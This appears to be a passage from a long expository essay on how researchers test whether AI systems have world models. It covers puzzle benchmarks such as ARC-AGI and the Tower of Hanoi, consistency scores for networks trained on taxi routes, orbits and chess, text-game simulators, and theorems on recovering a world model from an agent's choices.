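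Shojaee and colleagues then removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion, because most of the errors came far too early for a length limit to cause them. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255, roughly 400 tokens into the answer. Lawsen's suggestion that models stop early to avoid very long answers doesn't explain an illegal move, because stopping early would leave an unfinished list of legal ones.

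Random slips at a constant rate don't explain the failures on larger towers. If the chance of an error were the same on every move, a system that solves 97 per cent of five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, should solve about 78 per cent of eight-disk towers, which take 255 (0.97^(255/31) ≈ 0.78). The solutions Claude tried out in its reasoning were almost never correct with eight disks or more, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the tower. This is evidence against a reliable step-by-step procedure, although a system with a correct model of the rules might also make more errors when it has more disks to track.

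Lawsen's programs don't separate modelling from recall either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for teaching recursion, so a model could recall the program almost word for word. A counterfactual variant would be more informative. If the rules also forbid moving a disk directly between the two outer pegs, a three-disk tower takes 26 moves instead of 7, and the usual program breaks the rules on its first move. Even this variant appears in some textbooks, so an experimenter would do better to invent a less familiar restriction.

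The river crossings raise a similar issue. Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and often went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of this puzzle with larger numbers. But the three-pair version is the old jealous husbands puzzle with new characters, so a lack of examples can't easily explain that failure. The new characters may have kept the model from recognising the puzzle. Running it again with the husbands and wives would be a simple way to test this.

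All these thresholds are for models from early 2025 or earlier and can't be applied to 2026 models. Scores on another kind of puzzle have risen enormously since early 2025.

### Puzzles with invented rules

An experimenter can also invent a new problem instead of altering a familiar one. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of such puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The system then receives a new grid and has to produce exactly the grid that the rule would give.

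An ARC puzzle comes closer than the bullet problem to testing whether a system can build a model. The bullet problem states what is unusual about its world and relies on well-known physics for the rest, but in an ARC puzzle the solver has to find the rule. The solver can also reject any candidate rule that doesn't reproduce all the examples. However, the experimenter sees only the final grid, and two different rules sometimes produce the same grid.

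ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. Its designers accepted only test puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a machine can't fail because a puzzle is impossible. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported a top score of 3.0 per cent for AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 92.5 per cent in July 2026, and OpenAI's own table from September 2026 lists 95.0 per cent.

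Simple recall is a poor explanation for scores this high, because the organisers don't publish the puzzles they use for verified scores. Practice on similar puzzles is a more plausible explanation, since hundreds are public and developers can generate many more. A system trained on them could learn the kinds of rule that puzzle designers favour, such as reflecting a shape, recolouring it or moving it until it hits something. It could then solve a new puzzle by trying combinations of these rules, much as the improved coin program assembled rules from a supply of parts.

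Practice on the format alone is not enough, though. OpenAI's o3 could already solve about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it scored around 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Later systems must have gained something more, but we can't tell from the scores whether it was a better general ability to find rules or more practice on rules like those in the newer set.

Two changes to the puzzles would help to separate modelling from recall. An experimenter could keep the rules but change the format, for example by replacing the coloured grids with lists of invented words, and could also keep the grids but use unfamiliar kinds of rule. People would solve the same puzzles to show how much harder each change made them. If a system's score fell much more than people's scores did, practice would explain its original score better than modelling would.

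Even if practice accounts for much of the rise in scores, a system that finds the right combination of rules for a puzzle it has never seen is building a small model and applying it to a new case, not just recalling an answer. The high scores are good evidence that a system can do this within this kind of puzzle. They are much weaker evidence that it could do the same in an unfamiliar domain, particularly one like ARC-AGI-3, where it has to choose actions to discover the rules.

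## Do a system's predictions fit one consistent world?

An altered problem tests one answer at a time, but a system could get many separate answers right without using one model for all of them. Researchers can also compare a system's predictions with one another. If the system tracks the state of a domain, it should make the same predictions after different histories that lead to the same state.

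### Legal next steps

Researchers often test a network trained on games or routes by checking whether the next step it rates most probable is legal. A system with no world model can pass this test. In a stricter version of the four-room corridor, the walker may not try to move into a wall. The walker can always go back the way they came, so a system that always predicts the reverse of the last move will never predict an illegal one, even if it doesn't represent which room the walker is in.

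*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example based on the game Connect 4. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has space. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 disks. On more than 99 per cent of possible boards no column is full ((1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993), so a system that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move.

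They also prove that a system which identifies exactly the legal next steps after every possible history has recovered the whole domain. But a system can identify legal next steps almost perfectly and still be far from a correct model, because different states often allow the same next steps. In the corridor, both moves are legal from B and from C, so no question about a single next step can show whether a system tells these two rooms apart.

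### Histories that end in the same room

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, suggests a better test. It applies to domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A continuation is any series of further steps, not only the next one.

| Moves so far, starting in A | Room now | Legal continuations of two moves |
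|---|---|---|
| "right" | B | "left, right"; "right, left"; "right, right" |
| "right, right, left" | B | "left, right"; "right, left"; "right, right" |
| "right, right" | C | "left, left"; "left, right"; "right, left" |

The first two histories both end in B, so a system that tracks the room must allow the same continuations after each. "Right, right" ends in C and is the only one of the three histories after which the walker can go left twice.

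Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two kinds of score. To measure **compression**, they pick a state at random, choose two histories that lead to it, and sample continuations that the system allows after one history. The system gets 1 if it also allows all of these continuations after the other history, and 0 if it rejects any. The compression score is the average over many states.

To measure **distinction**, they choose two histories that lead to different states. Let T be the set of continuations that the rules allow after the first history but not the second, and M the set that the system allows after the first but not the second. T* and M* contain only those continuations in which the last step is the first to make a difference. Then

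recall = |T* ∩ M| / |T*|

precision = |M* ∩ T| / |M*|.

Recall is high if the system finds most of the real differences between states, and precision is high if the differences it finds are real.

Two imaginary systems show how the scores behave in the corridor. One allows both moves after every history. Its compression is perfect, but its recall is zero because it never tells two rooms apart. The other allows no more than three rights in total, which is correct for a walker who never turns back. It makes a compression error because it allows "right, right" after "right" but not after "right, right, left", although both histories leave the walker in B.

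The third system tracks the walker correctly but represents a fifth room beyond D. It has perfect compression, because histories that end in the same real room also end in the same imagined one. Its only mistakes are in distinction. For example, it allows "right, right" from both B and C, although only B has two rooms to its right. Compression therefore measures whether the predictions fit a single world, and distinction measures whether that world is the real one.

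Neither score would work in the original corridor, because a walker who moves into a wall stays put, which makes every continuation legal from every room. An experimenter would also have to ask which room the walker is in.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment in the 2024 paper used records of New York taxi rides from the first three months of 2014, which show where each ride began and ended. The researchers matched these places to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. The records don't include the routes drivers took, so the researchers computed routes instead. Each route became a line of text with a starting point, a destination, a compass direction for each move and an end marker. The networks received these lines of text but no map.

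The researchers trained transformers on each of three sets of routes to predict the next token. The first set contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks through the city, which did not depend on the taxi records.

The networks did very well on ordinary measures but much worse on the new ones. On the ordinary measures, they produced valid routes between new pairs of starting points and destinations 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read the current intersection from the networks' internal activity more than 90 per cent of the time.

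| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks told different situations apart almost perfectly. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, half the time it allowed a continuation after one and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was perfect when the test compared only the next move, so the inconsistency appeared only in later moves.

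They also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the intersections in their real positions and used real streets wherever they could. When a route took a street that didn't exist, they added one, choosing whichever let the route continue for longest. In the main version, no intersection could have more than four streets leaving it, and no street could span more than half a mile. On the map for the network trained on random walks, some streets labelled north-west ran towards the east, and others could exist only as flyovers. Even with the added streets, the procedure failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map.

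A network with a correct map might have produced a similar tangle by making a few slips. To check this, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes to create as many faulty routes as the network had produced. The map they drew from the resulting routes was much closer to the real one. This is the study's best evidence that the network's errors were not just occasional slips in using a correct map.

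Finally, they forced the networks to take detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per move | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with delays | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
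| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes averaged about 38 moves, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move would leave about two thirds of them without one (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). Only 69 per cent of routes were valid, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most routes invalid. A driver with a usable map would look for another way round. The network had been trained only on routes without detours, and could not find a valid way to continue after one.

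The network trained on random walks handled detours well despite its tangled map and its compression score of 0.50, which is harder to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' view that fragility results from an incoherent map. Its training routes wandered all over the city, so detours were not unusual for it. In this experiment, the distinction scores predicted how a network would handle detours better than the compression scores did.

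### From orbits to forces

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave other networks the same kind of extra training on invented tasks that the Othello networks had received. In one domain, which was nearly the same as the corridor, a walker stood on a line of two to five positions and could move left, move right or stay. With five positions, all five types of network tested always gave a legal move as their top prediction, but a rule that always answered "stay" would also have been legal every time.

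On the new tasks, the networks did well with two or three positions and worse as the number grew. They were scored on a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformative network and 1 is perfect. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same answer after histories that ended in the same position, and 0.68 for giving different answers after histories that ended in different ones. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence in order and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks were more likely to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, as B and C do in the corridor.

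The study's planetary network was a transformer with 109 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each described only by the positions of its bodies at regular intervals. In new solar systems, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

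In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that tracked this state should need little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it on examples from 9,000 solar systems, along with two from each of 1,000 test systems, and asked for the forces at other points in the test systems.

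They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, on five samples of the network's predictions. It returned five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave the true state to a very simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the training examples contained enough information for a system given the true state to make predictions consistent with the law.

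But the control had an advantage. The force depends on the planet's own mass, which barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have worked out that mass from the positions. The two known forces from each test system would help only if the network could use them to work out the missing mass. For another network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal those masses, the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. It at least grows with one mass and shrinks with distance, but it is still wrong, so the missing mass can't be the whole explanation.

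The strange formulas are also easy to over-interpret, because symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find for any predictions, even very noisy ones. The network may have learned no law of gravity at all, rather than five bizarre ones. Either way, it predicted orbits very accurately without having a representation it could readily use to predict forces.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer from the data that the numbers fell with the square of the distance from the sun. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether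 the models could apply Newton's law when the prompt makes clear that it applies, and there are no human scores for comparison.

### Small networks and strict scores

The taxi and orbit networks were small, and each learned from a single kind of data. A large language model's training data also includes descriptions of maps and explanations of gravity, and the model can work through a problem in writing before it answers. These experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent model, but not that language models lack one.

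A network trained to predict the next token can pass these tests if its training data cover the domain widely enough. In the taxi experiment, recall rose from 0.20 to 1.00 when the training data were random walks instead of shortest routes. The 2024 study also tested the two original Othello networks. The one trained on games between people had a compression score of zero, while the one trained on random legal games scored at least 0.98 on all three measures and played almost perfectly legal games after detours.

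The same study applied the scores to eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Ann is in seat 1 and Carl is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a consistent system should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score was 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

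This result may be less bad than it sounds, because one disagreement over five sampled statements was enough for a score of zero. Suppose a system judges each statement correctly 84 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. Two judgments of the same statement will agree about 73 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and all five pairs will agree only about 21 per cent of the time (0.73⁵), which matches GPT-4's score. That would still be a poor record on such small puzzles, but a system that usually works out the possible arrangements and often makes mistakes could produce it.

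The taxi scores are even stricter, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations, each running to the end of a route. If these averaged 50 moves, a network that contradicted itself at random on one move in 2,000 would pass only 47 per cent of the compression tests. No human driver could list permitted moves for thousands of intersections that reliably. The comparison with randomly altered routes partly answers this objection, because it suggests that the network's errors were not random, but it doesn't measure how rare the contradictions were.

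The scores also depend on what counts as allowing a move. A network gives every move some probability, so the researchers chose a cut-off of 1 per cent. When they lowered it to 0.01 per cent, compression for the network trained on random walks rose from about a half to 0.79, and both distinction scores stayed above 0.95. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. No cut-off made the network fully consistent, but it scores much better with a reasonable alternative cut-off than it does in the main result.

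In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid the cut-off by considering only a network's most probable move. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and tested each one against an opponent that always moved legally but chose its moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible.

One network, trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves more than 99.7 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. It made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games when its opponent simply played the moves the network rated most probable, and in 97 per cent when the opponent looked for weaknesses.

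A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, making an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games against the same opponent. But the rate rose to 86 per cent when each game began with 60 random legal moves, so its apparent reliability had depended partly on playing from positions like those in its training data.

All 24 networks made errors, but requiring a world model to be error-free is too strict. The networks received only a list of moves, so the fair comparison is with people playing blindfold chess, who also make illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity note that, in theory, no method is guaranteed to recover all the rules of a domain from examples alone, although a network could learn never to break them. A system's failure rate and any pattern in its failures are more informative than whether it ever fails.

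### Predicting the next state of a text game

A more direct test is to describe a situation and an action to a system and ask what happens next. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, using 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. They gave GPT-4 a list of every object and its properties, along with an action, and asked for the full list as it would be one step later. For example, if the action was turning on a sink with a cup in it, the new list should show the tap on and the cup full of water.

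When an action changed something, GPT-4 got the whole result right at most 59.9 per cent of the time. It did better on the direct effects of actions, such as the tap being on (up to 77.1 per cent), than on their consequences, such as the cup filling (up to 49.7 per cent). Many of its errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. Without the game's rules, its best overall score fell only to 54.1 per cent, so it must have relied heavily on what it already knew about things like sinks and cups.

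Small errors compound over many steps. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator with 59.9 per cent accuracy has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting ten steps in a row right. But four of the researchers averaged only 80 per cent on a sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst. By the same arithmetic, they would get ten steps in a row right about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). People can think ten steps ahead in a kitchen, so a useful model doesn't have to match every property exactly.

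These scores are also out of date as a measure of what language models can learn. A survey of text simulators, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports single-step accuracy of about 99 per cent in some structured text environments. At that rate, a simulator would get ten steps in a row right about 90 per cent of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because GPT-4 had seen one or two examples of a different game, whereas these simulators had trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs in the environment they had to predict.

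Researchers have also recently asked whether a simulator gets the important things right. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop where an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) is looking for a particular product. One predicted page is almost identical to the real one but leaves out that product. Another leaves out several products that the agent doesn't need. The first page is useless to the agent, but it scores higher on standard measures of textual similarity (0.97 against 0.86 on one of them).

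Huang and colleagues therefore score a predicted page by its effect on behaviour. They take the action that followed the real page in a recorded run, and let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that a separate language model gives to this action. The score is

−|ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page)|,

which is zero if the action is equally probable after both pages and negative otherwise. This is close in spirit to the Myhill–Nerode idea, because two pages count as equivalent if the same action is equally likely to follow. It also fits Craik's view that a model needs to resemble the world only in the respects that matter for its purpose.

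A second test is to let an agent carry out a task inside the simulator, then replay its actions in the real environment. In one text-adventure environment, the language model Qwen3-32B completed every task inside a simulator trained in the ordinary way, but only 49 per cent of the tasks succeeded when its actions were replayed in the real game. The same agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time when it acted in the real game from the start, so the simulator had evidently allowed actions that the real game did not.

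Training a simulator to improve the behaviour score reduced this problem for some agents. A very small language model falsely appeared to solve 85 of 200 adventure tasks with the old simulator and 19 with the new one. In the online shop, the share of tasks GPT-4o could really solve that also succeeded on replay rose from 76 to 84 per cent. For GPT-5, it barely changed, from 73 to 74 per cent.

The results depend on the agent as well as the simulator. GPT-5 succeeded on every adventure task even after acting in the old simulator, which predicted the exact next observation only 65 per cent of the time. GPT-5 may have relied on its own knowledge of how such games work and hardly needed the simulator's replies. Repeating the test with uninformative replies would show how much the simulator contributed. GPT-5 only chose actions in these experiments, while much smaller language models, with seven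 or eight billion parameters, simulated the environment, so its success doesn't measure how well it can predict what an action will do.

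## Can a world model be recovered from an agent's choices?

An agent may act without ever stating a prediction, as GPT-5 did in the text-adventure experiments. Its actions then have to serve as the evidence of whether it models the world. Developers also don't always give an agent a model to predict with. Zhu lists learning a policy directly from demonstrations, without explicitly modelling the environment, as one of three main approaches to building generalist agents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of it.

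Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that counts against Brooks's view. If an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer who sets the goals and watches its choices can work out the environment's transition function to within a known error. Two related methods were already familiar: planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a world model and a policy. The new method works out the world model from a goal and a policy.

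### Goals, depth and failure rate

The simplest goal in the proof is a set of states to reach, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained, so that the agent must achieve them in order. The number of goals in a chain is its **depth**, n. For example, "Reach D, then return to A" has a depth of 2. Chains can also be joined by "or", and the combined goal has the depth of its longest chain.

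These either-or goals matter most. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot needs some idea of how likely each plan is to work.

The **failure rate**, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it).

If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. Because the standard is relative to the best possible agent, a goal nobody could achieve doesn't count against the agent being tested. The same δ has to hold for every goal up to depth n.

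### Betting on a slippery floor

Suppose the floor in room B of the corridor is slippery. Moving right from B reaches C with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the walker in B. An experimenter wants to know whether an agent that has acted in this corridor has learned that probability.

The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. In both, the walker has to go to B and try to move right from there, ten times. If the agent's first move is "right", it achieves the goal when at most k of the ten attempts succeed. If its first move is "left", it achieves the goal when more than k succeed. The first move is therefore a bet on whether more than k attempts will succeed. Nothing the agent does later can improve its chances, because every attempt succeeds with the same probability and the walker can always get back to B.

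| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The experimenter raises k from zero until the agent switches. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, and dividing by the 10 attempts gives the right probability, 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing, which gives 0.65 here and 0.695 with 100 attempts, so the correction matters little when there are many attempts.

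An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but only slightly. At k = 7, the worse bet has 62 per cent of the better one's chance of success, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 can choose it, but an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can't. Even the less reliable agent can't choose the worse bet at k = 6 or k = 8, so it must switch at 7 or 8. The experimenter will then estimate the probability as 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every room, move and outcome gives the whole transition function.

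### The two theorems

The first theorem applies to any agent whose failure rate is at most δ for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate taken from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt adds two goals to the chain, one for making the move and one for its outcome, and the opening bet adds one more. A chain of 25 attempts therefore has a depth of 51, and one of 100 attempts has a depth of 201. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.053 at a depth of 201, so making four times as many attempts roughly halves this limit.

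Even a poor agent reveals a lot if it can handle long goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.053 at a depth of 1,801. Over so many attempts, a bet far from the right switching point has almost no chance of success, so even this agent can't place one.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. Suppose a trapdoor opens once in every thousand steps. At a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.003, three times the trapdoor's 0.001 probability of opening. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the trapdoor as if it never opened.

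The second theorem covers an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next step. It shows that the agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability. If the walker is in B and the goal is to be in C next, the right choice is "right" whether that move works 70 per cent of the time or 1 per cent, because "left" never works. The choice shows that "right" is at least as likely as "left" to reach C, but not how likely either move is to do so. Predictions of a single legal move had a similar weakness, since they could not distinguish B from C.

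The limitation comes from the kinds of goals the experimenter can set as well as from the short horizon. If the experimenter could also offer a bet on a coin of known bias, a one-step choice between the coin and the slippery floor would show which bet the agent thought it was more likely to win. Long chains of attempts make outside bets unnecessary, because the agent can choose between bets on how often the same transition will succeed.

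Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be trained to handle a wide range of long goals without learning a world model. They also think this makes such agents hard to build, because the range of goals an agent can handle is limited by how well anyone can learn the dynamics of its environment. Both conclusions depend on the demanding condition about failure rates, although the proof uses that condition only for a small set of n bets, not for every goal. The theorem may not cover an agent that does well at ordinary errands but has never faced such bets.

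### Reading a model that was known to be there

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps, and they trained ten agents, on different walks, for each length. In place of the proof's bets, they used simpler ones that set a run of successes against a run of failures. On the slippery floor, ten successes out of ten have a probability of about 0.028. Two failures out of two are more likely than that (0.09) and three out of three slightly less likely (0.027), so a good agent switches from betting on failures to betting on successes when the run of failures reaches three. That switch gives an estimate of about 0.72 for the probability of a single success.

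The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Depth up to 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, however long they had trained. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the first theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the experienced agents, which performed well on average. This is encouraging for experimenters, since no real system is likely to meet the theorem's condition on every goal.

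However, these agents planned with an explicit model built from their experience, so there was certainly a model for the algorithm to recover from their choices alone. Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' models rather than from the method. Ten thousand steps give about 100 observations for each combination of state and action, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can recover an agent's model, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without a model acquires one anyway.

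### Information in the choices

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out a world in which a vase can break permanently. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state at every step and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

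A more basic limit, which Richens and colleagues state explicitly, is that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent plans with that model or knows anything in a deeper sense. By this standard, a lookup table like Block's, with a stored first move for every goal, would also contain the transition function.

The figure of 0.7 has to come from the agent, because the experimenter's algorithm is the same for every agent and environment that meets the conditions, and its only information about the environment comes from the agent's choices. The algorithm therefore can't supply the model itself, in the way that a complicated probe might compute a board position that a network had never represented.

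The agent may not be able to do much with that figure. To place every bet correctly, it only needs to compare k/10 with a stored 0.7. An agent could store one such number for each transition and never combine two of them to work out where a route leads. It would do badly at many other goals, and so fail the theorem's condition as stated, but an experimenter could not tell this from the bets alone. An experimenter who wants evidence of a model in Craik's sense should add goals that depend on several different transitions.

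### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" would win half its bets, and no agent can win more than all of them, so its failure rate on these bets would never exceed one half, but an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, an observer can look for the value of k at which the agent starts to choose the other bet more than half the time.

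Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent sees the full state. The theorem still holds if the corridor is completely dark and all four rooms seem the same, because the goal sets no deadline and an agent that wanders at random will eventually have tried to move right from B ten times. The agent only has to place the right bet at the start, and it can achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

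This also weakens the natural reading of the original theorem. The bets test whether an agent knows how likely an event is, and require very little skill at navigation. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the real rooms. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the best choices in a completely dark corridor don't depend on the transition function, so nobody can recover it from them.

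*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers a more useful result for hidden states, about what an agent must remember. If two histories make different futures likely, an agent whose memory treats them as the same will lose some bets that a better agent would win. To keep its average losses low on a suitable set of bets, an agent therefore needs a memory that distinguishes such histories. This requirement is the counterpart for choices of the distinction score that Vafa and colleagues applied to predictions. The paper also shows that an observer can estimate the probability by repeating one bet at many thresholds and tracking how the agent's choices change. Because the result concerns average losses, it can remain useful even when an agent fails badly at a few bets.

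Choices can't reveal everything an agent knows. For one simple family of decisions between two actions, *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) identifies a summary of the history that is enough to choose the better action for every goal. An agent that remembered more would make the same choices as one that remembered only the summary.

### Guarantees for some transitions only

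The first theorem assumes one failure rate that covers every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot meet this condition at every depth if it chooses its moves by the goal and the present state alone. Suppose an agent's chance of completing some task is 95 per cent of the best possible. If its goal is to complete the task fourteen times in a row, its chance falls to 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent, of the best possible, and it keeps falling as the number of repetitions grows.

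The bets on the slippery floor don't accumulate errors in this way, so this undermines the extraction algorithm less than it may seem to. An agent that places its opening bet correctly and can always return to B loses nothing as the number of attempts grows. But the proof makes it implausible that a real agent would meet the condition for all goals, so Lu and colleagues check one transition at a time.

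Their bets are slightly different. The agent chooses between exactly r successes in N attempts and exactly r + 1. Each choice sets an upper or lower limit on the probability, assuming a given failure rate, and together the choices define an interval. If the true probability lies inside it, they certify the transition, and the estimate from the agent's choices is then wrong by at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

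When δ is small, this bound shrinks much faster than the original as the number of attempts grows. But its second term doesn't shrink at all. With a failure rate of 0.1, a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 attempts, this bound allows an error of about 0.032, while the original allows about 0.017.

The larger problem is that certification requires knowing the true probability in advance, which makes the method unsuitable for discovering how an environment works. The guarantee is also partly built into the check, because two numbers inside a narrow interval can't be far apart. The method still suits an experimenter who built the environment, since they know the true probabilities and want only to find out which of them the agent knows.

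Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a 625-state maze, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed the check. The agents found the key and opened the door by nearly optimal routes, but on the way to the pen and paper they behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model learned from limited experience. A world model can therefore be reliable in some places and poor in others, and bets about single transitions can help show where it is reliable.

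### Good regulators, beliefs and causes

A famous older theorem is similar but weaker. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule for what to do in each state, and they counted that rule as the model.

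The rule can be as trivial as always moving left, which keeps the corridor walker in room A. This works from every room, and the agent doesn't need to know where the walker is or how many rooms there are. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". It offers a replacement that covers all good regulators, but the replacement's notion of a model still allows trivial models. So good control of one variable is poor evidence of a world model. The argument from a wide range of goals is stronger because always moving left fails when the goal is to reach room D.

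The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules of rationality, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of its outcomes, given some set of beliefs. These rules require the preferences to be consistent, but the beliefs can still be false. If an agent always moves left, an observer could say that it wants to be in A and knows the corridor, or that it wants to be in D and believes the corridor is reversed. Savage avoids this ambiguity by requiring the agent to rank all its possible actions, not just reveal its favourite.

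Richens and colleagues assume competence instead of rationality. Because the experimenter sets the goals and checks the agent's success in the real environment, their method recovers the real transition function. That check matters because, as Lu and colleagues show, when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can always invent a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as success.

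A variant of the theorem recovers the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong, if the agent acts nearly as well as possible given those beliefs. This would identify the system that represents the corridor as a loop. If asked to bet on how often a move to the right from D leads to A, the system would always bet on "more than k", and the experimenter would infer that it assigns this outcome a probability of 1. The system would lose its bets because the real probability is 0.

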